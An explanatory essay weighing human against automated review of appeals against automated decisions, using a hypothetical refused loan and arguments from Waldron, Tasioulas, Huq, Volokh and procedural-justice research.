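# Human or automated review of appeals against automated decisions

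## What an appeal against an automated decision allows a person to do

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person by applying a rule or a statistical model to data about them. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to screen job applicants, and social media companies use them to remove posts. A person who thinks a decision is wrong can sometimes appeal, which means asking for it to be reconsidered. The person who appeals is the appellant, and the reviewer is the person or system that reconsiders the decision and can confirm or change it.

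For a long time, only people could review appeals, because nothing else could read a complaint and respond to it. Software can now do both, so an organisation that automates its decisions can also choose who or what hears the appeals. In human review, a person has the authority to change the result, with or without help from software. In automated review, a system decides the appeal without a person. In combined review, a person consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. People disagree about which of these an appellant should get, and the answer depends a good deal on what the appellant is trying to do.

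*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) distinguishes systems that decide on their own from systems whose output helps a human to decide. Developers train many of these systems on records of past decisions to predict, for example, how likely a borrower is to repay or an employee is to do well. The distinction between deciding and helping to decide is not firm, since a clerk who approves every score above a threshold and refuses every score below it adds nothing to the score. Even so, some legal rights to human intervention depend on it.

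### A loan refused at 55 points

In a hypothetical case, a lender's model gives each applicant a score, and the lender refuses anyone below 60. One applicant scores 55. The lender's records wrongly show a missed payment, but the fall in income they show is real. The applicant was ill for part of the year and has since recovered, but the model has a field only for income, not for the reason it fell.

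The applicant can do four different things with an appeal, and each asks something different of the reviewer.

The simplest use of an appeal is to correct a fact. The applicant sends a bank statement showing the payment, the reviewer checks it and deletes the false record of a missed payment, and the lender runs the model again. Nobody has to question the model or exercise much judgement. Whether the new score reaches 60 depends on how heavily the model weighs a missed payment.

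The applicant can also add information, in this case a doctor's letter about the illness. Running the model again would not help, because it has no field for the letter and would return the same score. The reviewer has to be able to consider a kind of evidence that the first decision left out and decide how much it matters.

The applicant can also argue that the rule fits the case badly. Lenders look at income because a drop in it is often a sign of trouble ahead, but a drop is weaker evidence of trouble when its cause has ended. This argument uses the information about the illness to make a claim about the rule's purpose. If the reviewer accepts it, the same reasoning applies to every other applicant who has recovered from an illness, and the lender may have to change the model. Appellants may also want to challenge the model's design. The Australian government's draft ethics framework for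 AI proposed that people should be able to challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 of the responses to that proposal and found that some respondents also wanted people to be able to challenge the training data, the choice of features and the decision rules. Several of these respondents doubted that an individual could mount such a challenge against a system too complex or too secret to inspect.

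Finally, the applicant can ask for leniency. Suppose the lender has corrected the record, accepts that the illness is over, and still arrives at 58. The applicant might say that two points is not much and the past year has been hard, and ask the lender to make an exception. The applicant is not claiming that the decision was wrong. A reviewer can grant this request only if they have discretion to depart from the rule, and every exception raises the question of what the lender owes the other people who scored 58 and did not ask.

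Real appeals often mix these purposes, but separating them is useful because a reviewer who is excellent at one may be bad at another. For example, a system that can check a bank statement in a second may have no authority to make exceptions, while a sympathetic employee who has that authority may overlook a wrong entry in the payment record.

A lender might offer "recourse", which resembles an appeal but isn't one. Computer scientists use the term for tools that list changes that would flip a model's prediction, such as a higher income or a smaller loan. As Lyons and colleagues explain, citing work by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, recourse in this narrow sense assumes that the original decision was correct. It would tell the loan applicant how to qualify next year but do nothing about a payment that the applicant has already made.

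All four uses also depend on the applicant knowing what information the lender holds. Someone told only "application declined" has no reason to send a bank statement. Houston's school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to dismiss them. Twelve teachers and their union sued, arguing that they had no meaningful way to challenge the results because the company that designed the system treated its source code and methods as trade secrets. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, use the case to show why a right of appeal is of little use without information. They point to a remedy in Australian administrative law, which governs decisions by government departments. A person with a right to appeal can request a "statement of reasons", which should set out the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons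 for the decision. An equivalent statement is hard to produce for an opaque model, but the loan applicant would need only a list of the entries that went into the score to find the false one.

### Who looks again, and what they can change

Australian administrative law is also a useful guide to the kinds of review because it distinguishes between them. If the lender had been an Australian government agency, the applicant might have had three ways to seek review.

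Internal merits review comes first in most cases. The agency that made the decision reconsiders, usually through a different official, whether it was right on the facts, the law and the policy. This is cheap and quick, and the agency is well placed to reverse its own mistakes, but it is also judging its own decision.

External merits review goes to a separate body such as a tribunal. The tribunal considers the same question as the internal reviewer, without the agency's stake in the answer, and can make a fresh decision in the agency's place. It could look at the bank statement and the doctor's letter and grant the loan. It can hear only the types of case that legislation has assigned to it, and only from people the decision affects.

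Judicial review is narrower. As Lyons and colleagues describe it, the court considers only whether the decision-making process was lawful. It cannot make a new decision, though it can order the original decision-maker to decide again. If an applicant showed that the agency had ignored something the law required it to consider, the agency would have to decide again, but it could lawfully refuse the loan a second time. A court is the most independent of the three, but perhaps the least useful to this applicant because it has no power to be lenient. It might help if the applicant argued that the rule itself was unlawful.

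This scheme mostly does not apply to private companies. In its response to the ethics framework, the Law Council of Australia described a shorter appeal process for them, in which a person goes first through the company's own dispute process and then to an independent regulator.

These arrangements don't settle whether the reviewer must be human, because the people who designed them never had to ask. Lyons and colleagues found that the responses to the framework that the government collected in 2019 relied heavily on procedures built for human decisions. Several insisted on human review, and only a couple considered contesting a decision within the AI system or through another one. Lyons and colleagues also ask whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision again. For the loan applicant, the answer depends on what the second system can read. The same model with the same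 data will give 55 every time. Corrected data may change the result, and a different system that can read a doctor's letter comes closer to providing a fresh review.

### Being answered and changing the result

An appeal can offer a person dialogue and influence, which are easy to confuse. Dialogue here means an exchange in which the appellant makes a case, the reviewer responds, and the appellant can reply. Influence means that what the appellant says or submits can change the result. People who call an appeal a sham may have lacked either one.

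An appeal can let a person influence a decision without any dialogue. The loan applicant uploads the bank statement to a web page, and software matches it against the payment record and removes the false entry. The new score clears 60, and an approval arrives by email. The applicant gets the loan without anyone responding to what they said.

Dialogue can also exist without influence. Suppose a bank employee spends half an hour on the phone with the applicant, asks sensible questions about the illness, explains how the score works and answers each objection patiently, but has no power to change or override the score. The applicant has had a real conversation, but it could not have changed the refusal.

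Some appeals give people no chance to discuss the decision. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation, 230 of whom had appealed. According to a summary by Lyons and colleagues, some of those who appealed received no instructions on how to do so, some never got a reply or a resolution, and some complained that they could not reach a human. Another 245 users had not appealed, in some cases because they expected no response. These are users' own accounts, so they cannot establish how often the platforms changed a decision without telling anyone.

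To know whether an appellant influenced a decision, one has to know whether a different submission, or none, would have changed the result. A reversal alone does not prove influence, because a reviewer could ignore the appellant's letter and still reverse the decision after happening to notice a false entry in the file, or by tossing a coin.

### Control over the evidence and control over the decision

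In the 1970s the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker drew a similar distinction when they studied how people judge procedures for settling legal disputes. They sorted the procedures by who holds two kinds of control. According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, they defined decision control as the degree to which the disputants can dictate the outcome by themselves, and process control as "control over the development and selection of information" on which the decision will rest.

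Disputants in ordinary courts have no decision control, but they have much more process control in an adversarial trial than in an inquisitorial procedure. In an adversarial trial, the model in England and the United States, the parties investigate and present their own evidence, and the judge or jury decides. In an inquisitorial procedure, which Thibaut and Walker associated with continental Europe, the court gathers the evidence and decides.

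An automated decision like the loan refusal gives the applicant less process control and less decision control than any courtroom would. The lender chose the fields, filled them from its own records and set the threshold. An appeal gives back some process control, but how much depends on the details of the appeal and on how process control is defined. In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler describes it as control over the opportunity to present evidence, which a web form with a comment box provides. Thibaut and Walker meant a say over which information the decision-maker will use, and the form gives the applicant little of that.

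Influence falls between their two categories. An appellant with influence can affect the decision through what they present, but the reviewer makes it.

Thibaut and Walker found that people preferred procedures in which they could present their own evidence, and thought them fairer, even when someone else made the final decision. In *Procedure* (1976), LaTour, Houlden and colleagues from the same research team predicted that people would prefer procedures that gave disputants more control over the evidence and a third party more control over the decision. The team had earlier found that people were keener on procedures that limited the third party's control when the available evidence was against them. This finding applies to appeals because somebody who has just scored 55 is in that position.

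The psychologist Gerald Leventhal asked how people judge the way an organisation hands out rewards. In 1980 he proposed six rules by which people might evaluate such a procedure, which Bobocel and Gosse list in *Procedural Justice*. One is correctability, meaning that a fair procedure provides opportunities to modify and reverse incorrect decisions. The other rules are that the procedure should be consistent across people and over time, free of bias, accurate, representative of everyone concerned, and compatible with prevailing ethical standards. Leventhal was largely speculating, but later research partly supported him. In one such study, from 1986, managers described what had made their own performance evaluations fair or unfair, and the ability to appeal was among the factors they named.

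Correctability is the plainest justification for having appeals, and it fully justifies an appeal over the wrong entry in the loan file. It gives little support to a plea for leniency, because the decision was not incorrect, and Leventhal's consistency rule counts against making an exception. Sevier reports experiments suggesting that the public notices this sort of difference. People saw disputes over a factual question, such as who committed a murder, as mainly about truth, and disputes that required judging someone's conduct against a standard as mainly about justice. They were more willing to accept a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure matched the dispute. Given these results, the loan applicant could reasonably want one kind of review for the missed payment and another for the plea for an exception.

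### Speaking before the decision, after it, or not at all

Thibaut and Walker thought that people care about putting their case for a practical reason. As Bobocel and Gosse explain, they took process control to be a form of indirect control over the outcome, so people want to present evidence because it helps them to win. The rival explanation is that people value being heard in itself, perhaps because it shows that others take them seriously. Researchers call the chance to state one's views before a decision "voice", and they have repeatedly found that it makes even an unwelcome decision seem fairer. But most of those results fit both explanations, because anyone who speaks before a decision may be hoping to sway it.

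Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley designed an experiment to distinguish between the explanations in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task, and the experimenter set each student a goal for it. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to make a difference, and the rest could not give it at all. The researchers also gave each student information relevant to the task, irrelevant information or none. The students then rated how fair the procedure had been.

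Students who spoke beforehand gave the highest ratings and students who never spoke gave the lowest. Those who spoke afterwards came in between.

Students in the middle group had no more power over the goal than those who stayed silent, so their higher ratings must have come from being heard. The students who spoke beforehand were also heard, but the experimenter might take their advice, so the further rise in their ratings roughly reflects the value of possible influence. The researchers checked this against how much control the students felt they had. Perceived control explained only part of the effect of voice, so Thibaut and Walker had identified one reason for wanting a say but were wrong to treat it as the only one.

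Comparing early and late speakers only roughly isolates the effect of influence, because timing changes other things too. Being asked for an opinion after the matter is closed can seem like an empty courtesy, and irritation at this may explain some of the gap between the two groups. The stakes were also low, since the decision only set a target for a laboratory task. The listener was a human experimenter, so the students' ratings cannot establish whether being heard by software has the same value.

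An appeal comes after the original decision but before the reviewer's. A loan applicant whose reviewer can change the result is like the students who spoke first. If the reviewer can't change it, the applicant is like the students who spoke too late, and the experiment suggests that even this will feel fairer than having no chance to speak. That is some comfort to the applicant, but it also gives the lender a temptation, since it could improve its fairness ratings by hiring good listeners without changing any scores.

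## The case for a human reviewer

The lawyers and philosophers who think that a person must review appeals want the person who listens to be the person who decides. A lender that hired good listeners but changed no scores would not satisfy them. Courts mostly agree with them for now. Stern (2024), a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, describes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI cannot and should not replace judges' decisions, "at least for the present".

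The qualification matters because some arguments for a human reviewer rest on things that machines do badly, and would fail if a machine could converse and judge as well as a person. Other arguments would still hold. Most people who make these other arguments have judges and juries in mind, so applying them to a refused loan takes some care.

### The right to be heard

Waldron (2011) argues in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* that when ordinary people call for the rule of law, they usually want courts and fair procedures. Legal philosophers had mostly defined the ideal by formal qualities of the rules, such as being public, clear and stable. Waldron adds ten procedural demands that apply whenever a government imposes a penalty, a stigma or a serious loss on someone. They include a hearing before an impartial tribunal, the chance to present evidence and argue about what the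 rules mean, and reasons that respond to what the person said. The tenth is a right of appeal to a higher tribunal "of a similar character".

This argument depends heavily on the tribunal's duty to respond. Waldron criticises the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz for describing courts only by their output, a binding ruling on how a rule applies to someone. A secret military commission could produce such a ruling without ever meeting the person.

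Waldron was writing about courts and detention camps rather than software, so an argument for a human reviewer needs a further premise. The full argument might go like this. Anyone who faces a serious loss has a right to be heard. To be heard, they need a decision-maker who could be persuaded by their arguments, exercises independent judgement, and gives reasons that respond to those arguments. Only a person can meet these conditions, so a person must decide the appeal.

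Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, explain why a judge should be both open to persuasion and independent. A judge who has reached a conclusion before hearing one side cannot give that side a fair hearing, but a judge who always agrees with the latest argument or the most skilful advocate is also a bad judge. The decision should be "responsive to but not determined by" the advocates' arguments. This standard does not specify a human judge, and Suttle and Lillis use it to test language models.

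The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) gives a reason to think that machines cannot justify their decisions. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, he starts from a passage in Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries to the next patient. The other treats free citizens, learns from them, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until they consent. Tasioulas compares the slaves' doctor to a machine-learning system trained on a vast store of data. Such a system may give the right answer, but the patterns it finds in the data do not justify that answer. His example is Lex Machina, which predicts the results of American patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claim. It may predict results better than patent lawyers do, but it does so without applying patent law.

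For Tasioulas, the stated reasons must be what produced the decision, so adding a written justification afterwards would not be enough. Tasioulas calls this kind of explanation "a fool's gold version" of the real thing. Suppose the lender's model rejected the applicant's appeal on the same figures as before, and a second program then wrote a courteous letter about the illness. The letter might contain good reasons for refusing the loan, but the applicant's argument would have had no effect on the result.

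The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks none of this should count against a machine. As Tasioulas reports, Volokh would in principle let AI replace judges if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges, because "what matters is the result, not the process". Tasioulas replies that people often care how a decision comes about. Someone choosing a life partner has reason to choose well, but also reason to make the choice themselves, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better.

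The reply shows that process can matter, but not that the right process needs a human. Tasioulas concedes that critics will accuse him of comparing machines with idealised people, since human reasoning is often opaque and judges' explanations are sometimes little more than rationalisations. On opacity he cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and is a critic of the proposed right. Tasioulas answers that a shared human nature helps people interpret one another, and that it is always possible for a human judge to live up to the ideal. That possibility does little to help an applicant whose reviewer decided hastily and made up the reasons later.

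The right to be heard depends on both dialogue and influence. It would not exclude a machine that changed its decisions in response to good arguments, resisted bad ones and reported its actual reasons. Today's language models can read the doctor's letter and write a reasoned reply, which is well beyond what the statistical systems Tasioulas discusses can do. It is harder to establish whether the reasons in the reply are the ones that produced the decision.

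### What a person could do with the illness

A human reviewer can read the doctor's letter and see that it matters, although the model has no field for it. She could ring the employer to confirm that the applicant is back at work, ask whether the illness is likely to return, and compare the applicant's finances before the illness with those of recent months. If the answers are reassuring, she could disregard the fall in income and approve the loan, or offer a smaller one. She could also warn her colleagues that the model treats people who have recovered from an illness as if they were still in trouble.

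The general argument for discretion is that people write rules and build models in advance, and cannot foresee every circumstance that will matter. Applying a rule strictly to a case that nobody foresaw will sometimes produce an unjust result. To prevent this, a reviewer must be able to recognise the new circumstance and have the authority to depart from the rule. A machine can use only the factors its designers built it to use, so the reviewer must be a person.

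Lawyers call this kind of departure from a rule equity. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, listed a lack of equity and deafness to pleas for mercy among the common fears about AI in court. Not everyone sees a lack of equity as a loss. Tasioulas notes that Kant called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard".

Discretion depends on influence, because the letter is useless unless it can change the result. Discretion does not strictly need dialogue, since a reviewer could notice the letter in the file and act on it without speaking to the applicant. Better machines weaken the argument from discretion more than any other argument for a human reviewer. The lender's scoring model uses only the factors its designers chose, but a language model can read a letter about a circumstance that nobody planned for and work out why it is relevant. The reviewer would still need authority to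 depart from the score, which the lender could grant to a person or to a system.

The most serious objection is that people use discretion inconsistently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judgements "noise". Tasioulas repeats their example of the American asylum system, where a study of randomly assigned applications found that one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Two loan applicants with the same illness and the same letter might likewise get different answers from different employees.

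Tasioulas replies that departing from a rule is noisy only when there is no good reason to depart, or when decision-makers fail to follow the good reasons that exist. The end of an illness is a good reason to give less weight to the income lost to it, so a reviewer who consistently acts on that reason adds no noise. This is right, but it makes the case for human discretion depend on how well actual reviewers identify good reasons, and the asylum figures are not encouraging.

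Even well-used discretion makes decisions harder to predict. Waldron accepts that letting people argue about what a rule means has this effect on the law, and he thinks the tension between argument and predictability is largely unavoidable. A lender that publishes a threshold of 60 and then hears arguments about illness can no longer tell applicants exactly where they stand. That uncertainty may be worth accepting for the sake of the applicant with the letter, but someone deciding whether to apply at all might prefer a fixed threshold.

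### Treating the applicant as an individual

The score of 55 is based on whether earlier borrowers with similar records repaid their loans, so to the applicant it can seem to describe other people. Several scholars reviewed by Lyons and colleagues connect the ability to contest a decision with human dignity and autonomy. Part of the idea is that a person is entitled to be treated as more than a set of figures.

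One argument for human review is that people have their own view of their conduct and circumstances and can explain it, so deciding their case without considering that view treats them as objects. By this reasoning, a person should hear the appeal because a machine can only assess data, which leaves that view out.

Waldron defends the premise about people by contrasting the application of a rule to a human being with a decision about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, neither of which can explain itself. A hearing treats people as "beings capable of explaining themselves". Elsewhere, in *Law, Dignity and Self-Control*, Waldron suggests that dignity was originally a matter of high rank, and that modern law gives this rank to everyone. English law once made elaborate distinctions of rank, even about debt. In 1606, officers stopped the Countess of Rutland's coice in London and held her for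 about a week over an alleged debt of £1,000. The court of Star Chamber ruled the arrest unlawful and punished both the officers and the creditor. People of high rank could expect officials to take their word seriously, and on Waldron's account everyone now can.

This argument depends mainly on dialogue, because the applicant needs someone to explain things to. The reviewer's influence over the decision matters only because a reviewer who could never change it would have little reason to pay attention.

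In *The Dignity of Legal Subjects*, a response to Waldron's collected essays on dignity, Huq (2024) finds a "chasm" between the institutions Waldron recommends and the aim of advancing dignity. He also argues that dignity is not a plausible standard for evaluation in most circumstances. Waldron himself reports that in 2008 the Supreme Court of Canada stopped using dignity as its test for discrimination because the idea had proved abstract and hard to apply. Waldron blames this on some "pedantic academic articles".

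A human reviewer may not consider the applicant's point of view. A clerk who gives the file two minutes and ticks a box, for example, ignores it. An automated reviewer that asked about an applicant's illness and followed up on the answers would give that point of view considerable attention.

One answer to the objection is Tasioulas's idea of reciprocity, which means that citizens and officials recognise each other as agents who can weigh reasons and act on them. Citizens use the law to decide what to do, officials use the same law to decide their cases, and in a trial each side can address the other's reasoning. Reciprocity exists between human beings in general and also between members of one political community. Juries extend it by allowing ordinary citizens to judge. A machine might handle an explanation perfectly, but on this view it cannot recognise the person who gave it as an agent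 of this kind, because it is not one itself.

The dignity argument therefore has two versions. In the first, dignity requires careful attention to what a person says about their own case, which a good enough machine could provide. In the second, it requires recognition by another agent of the same kind, which a machine could not provide however well it conversed or judged. Which version people accept will tend to depend on whether they think respect consists in how someone treats you or in a relationship between persons. The second version is harder to apply to the loan than to a court case, because a judge acts in the name of a community to which the litigant usually belongs, whereas the lender's employee acts for the lender.

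### Someone to answer for the decision

Suppose the refusal came with a signed note from an employee, saying that she had read the doctor's letter and explaining why it had not changed her mind. The applicant could ask her to explain further, complain to her manager, and blame her if she had been careless. When a refusal is based on a score, the applicant has no one to blame for that particular decision.

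The argument from responsibility is that a person who suffers a serious decision is entitled to have someone answer for it. Someone can answer for a decision only if they made it as their own commitment and can stand behind it. Machines do not make commitments, so a person must make the decision.

Tasioulas says that a human judge can commit to following the law, to keeping official decisions in line with it, and to a particular ruling as what the law requires in the case. He thinks that being subject to someone who is answerable in this way is valuable in itself, even to people who lose. Litigants may want their day in court even when they have little hope of winning. He also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even when they knew that the human might make more errors. Dhami would choose the algorithm,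 but Tasioulas sees some wisdom in the offenders' preference. People also expect humans to be easier to influence, which could explain the preference instead.

A reviewer can be responsible for a decision even if nothing the applicant said would have changed it. This responsibility requires dialogue only in that someone must answer questions afterwards.

Tasioulas thinks a judge, who answers directly to the person in the case, has a different kind of responsibility from the people behind an automated system. Defenders of automation can point out that executives chose to use the system and engineers selected the data and the type of model, so people are already responsible for what it does. Tasioulas calls this "distal answerability" and agrees that it is vitally important, but he notes that the designers answer in a general way to everyone the system affects, often for decisions they did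 not anticipate.

This argument works well against a lender that blames the algorithm, but it is less clear how it applies to a lender that names a manager to answer for every automated refusal. If the manager examines each case and adopts the decision as her own, she is in effect reviewing it. But if she signs without looking, she is answerable only in name, as is a human reviewer who simply defers to a machine's recommendation. The employee on the phone who cannot change the score is even worse off, because the applicant can blame her for a decision she had no part in. Responsibility is therefore a reason for human review only when the reviewer has time to judge the case and the power to decide it.

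This argument would still apply to a machine that conversed and judged as well as a person, because neither ability amounts to making a commitment. Tasioulas says the same of the more general AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates, because it would pursue goals it had not chosen for moral reasons. The argument would no longer exclude a machine that could choose its own commitments for moral reasons, but the applicant would then also need some way to hold the machine to account.

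### Judges who could be judged

A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be a defendant too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility and argue that it is a reason for humans to keep making some judgements. The possibility of changing places brings a sense of "there but for the grace of god" to judging. It also makes judgement a form of self-rule, because the people who apply the rules must live under them.

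Brennan-Marquez and Henderson start from the idea that in a democracy, people should govern themselves. When some people judge others, they argue, this is self-rule only if the judges are vulnerable to the same kind of judgement (role-reversibility). A machine is not, because it cannot go to prison or need a loan, so replacing human judges with machines would turn self-rule into something else. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. They do not claim that role-reversibility was the historical reason for juries, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it.

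A reviewer who might one day need a loan herself meets this argument's requirement, even if she reads the file without speaking to the applicant and nothing in it moves her. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call the argument "deontic", meaning that it does not rest on producing better results. It is meant to hold even if machines became demonstrably superior by every utilitarian measure.

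In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. It may be necessary only when judges are human. Restraint could be one such end, since a person who might face the same treatment has a reason not to be cruel or self-serving. A machine with no interests of its own may not need that reason.

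One possible reply is Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's argument that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy is impossible to automate "even in principle". The claim is milder in UConn School of Law's more recent *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarizes a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave in February 2026 and describes mercy as "far harder to automate" than justice. Brennan-Marquez reasoned that justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

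The loan applicant who still has 58 points after every correction is asking for something like mercy. A lender could easily program a system to approve a few applicants who fall just short. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could answer that this is only a looser rule, or a lottery, and that mercy requires someone who imagines being in the applicant's position and decides to overlook the two missing points. If they are right, a machine cannot show mercy, but it can still produce the result the applicant wants. Tasioulas also points out that rules can provide for mercy, since sentencing guidelines can make an offender's repentance a reason for leniency.

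Role-reversibility also raises doubts about many human reviewers. A credit officer with a large salary may never need the kind of loan under review, and a judge who is a citizen will not have to seek asylum in her own country. If the possibility of changing places makes a judgement legitimate, it should matter which humans do the reviewing. A lender applying this idea might recruit reviewers from among its borrowers.

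Tasioulas does not think these considerations settle the matter everywhere. His project on AI and human rights includes a proposed "right to a human decision", according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, but his chapter says that people will have to weigh the loss of answerability and reciprocity against gains in consistency and efficiency in each setting. For the loan applicant, the balance could differ for each request in the appeal. Little is lost if software corrects a payment wrongly recorded as missed, because the applicant wants an accurate record and can check that the lender has corrected it. A human reviewer can add the most when considering the plea to overlook two points, though this is also the request on which two reviewers are most likely to disagree.

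## The case for an automated reviewer

People who favour automated review often start from flaws in human review. For example, if the answer to a plea for leniency depends on which employee opens the file, a right to a human reviewer partly leaves the outcome to chance. Their weaker claim is that a machine may review an appeal because nobody has given a good enough reason to insist on a human. Their stronger claim is that a machine should review an appeal when it would do so better, or when the only realistic alternative is no review.

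Even the modest claim goes against official opinion. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to have a person with final authority review an AI system's important decisions.

### Four grounds for a human, and Huq's replies

Huq rejects this kind of right. He writes about governments' use of machine learning to predict, for example, whether a defendant on bail will commit another crime, and he considers four grounds for insisting on a human.

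The first argument is accuracy. Huq says machines usually make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can do. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, attribute this to less bias, less noise and fewer slips, such as typing errors and lapses of memory. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, distrust arguments that begin with human failings, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A machine could be better than people at prediction and still be worse at deciding. Langford (2020) wants critics of automation to produce evidence and to compare machine failures with human ones.

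The second ground is the interest of the person affected, who may want to take part in the decision. Huq doubts that taking part is valuable enough in itself to support a right. Most criminal defendants take part through a lawyer, and many find the procedure as baffling as any algorithm. He also questions whether a human hearing is more dignified. An official may judge someone in a few minutes, discuss their failings in public and take a dislike to them. Nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it cannot support a right.

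People also want to take part because they know things the decision-maker does not. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost her chance of federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

Huq responds that we should count all the appeals, including the bad ones. He imagines a claimant named Elizabeth Taylor, who appeals even though the system rightly refused her claim. The human reviewer hears from both women and has no easy way to tell which is honest. If Elizabeth wins, she may take a benefit that a needier person would have received. Huq expects wealth and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claim. He also cites studies in which probation officers overrode a risk score and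 made the predictions less accurate overall. He concludes that human review generally seems to increase errors, and borrows the term "undue process" for a safeguard that does more harm than good.

The probation studies are weak evidence about a case like Catherine Taylor's. An officer who overrides a score is second-guessing a prediction, whereas a reviewer who reads the loan applicant's bank statement is correcting a fact that went into one. Huq also replies that such mistakes call for better data, and that correcting them one at a time can keep a bad system going. This is good advice for the lender, but the applicant needs the false entry removed now. Huq adds that when a rule sets in advance which facts count, a reviewer has no use for any others. On that view the doctor's letter is irrelevant, which will not satisfy an applicant who objects that the rule leaves out illness.

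The third ground is that a government decision-maker should have reasons for what it does to people and should treat them as individuals. Huq points out that officials often act without giving reasons, as when a judge overrules an objection. A system's designers do have reasons for choosing its data and its goal, although they make those choices long before any particular case. Human judgement also relies on generalisations, and a machine can take account of facts about one person.

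The last ground is that machine decisions may give governments and large companies more power over everyone else. Huq shares this worry, but thinks scattered individuals with a right to appeal can do little about it.

### A right to a better machine

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to other work. Audits and tests of the whole system would be the main checks. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* puts the idea more simply, as a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them.

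Huq would exclude machines from questions that have too little data or no measurable outcome to predict, and from decisions with an ethical element.

Huq's proposal would protect the loan applicant from a badly made model, but it does not include an appeal. He says the main question about Catherine Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed, and that one error does not prove it was. An audit would give an applicant with a bank statement neither dialogue nor influence. Huq therefore supports the modest claim that there is no general right to a human, but he does not show that a machine can hear an appeal. In 2020 he saw no prospect of machines making ethical decisions in the foreseeable future.

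Language models have since changed what defenders of automation can claim. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examines whether these models can approximate the judgements of reasonableness that the law requires in disputes about negligence, consent and contracts. Huq wanted to reserve this kind of decision for people. The 2025 article also dismisses as "quaint" the argument that judges must be able to change places with the people they judge.

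### Volokh's test

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes a test for whether a machine is good enough to judge. The test is named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers complete the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. It doesn't have to match the best performers, because most of the people it would replace are of ordinary ability.

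For judges, the task is to write opinions, and the panel might be retired judges. Volokh asks the panel which opinions persuade them, because lawyers often disagree about the correct answer and so there is no answer key. An evaluator who is really persuaded by an opinion comes to believe that its result is right.

The organisers test questions of fact differently, using cases in which they know who was lying and scoring the program on accuracy. An automated reviewer of loan appeals would have to pass both tests, since it would need to be accurate about the missed payment and persuasive in answering the argument about the illness.

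Volokh suggests a way to build such a judge. The program writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, estimates which opinion would persuade readers most, and adopts that result. This partly answers Tasioulas's complaint about justifications that come after the decision. If the program refused the loan, it would be because it could defend refusal best, so the quality of the reasons would have helped produce the outcome. A skilled writer can make a bad result look good, but Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting clever advocates.

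The panel can also judge qualities other than legal skill. If people want compassion, its members can say which decisions they find most compassionate. Volokh grants that a machine may be incapable of compassion, but he thinks people need compassionate judgments more than they need a judge who feels compassion.

Volokh compares the final step to a promotion. A law firm checks a junior lawyer's drafts until the partners trust the lawyer's work, and then stops checking each one. A court could do the same with software whose drafts its judges almost never change. He would start with arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept a private decision. A consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable answers, and endorse any program that gave those answers. A lender could adopt this arrangement for its appeals without waiting for a change in the law.

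Passing the test would still leave some doubts. The panel needs to see what the appellant submitted, because an opinion can be persuasive while ignoring the appellant's best point. Good average performance can also hide rare, bizarre failures. Volokh admits that a program might respond to some irrelevant phrase that happened to correlate with success in its training data.

The choice of evaluators matters too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that language models averaged below 40 per cent for substance on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts. An automated examiner gave too much credit for style and length, and sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as close to a pass. Stronger models have appeared since, so the low marks are a poor guide to how a current model would do. But the examiner's mistakes are still a reason to be wary of using software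 to run Volokh's test to save money.

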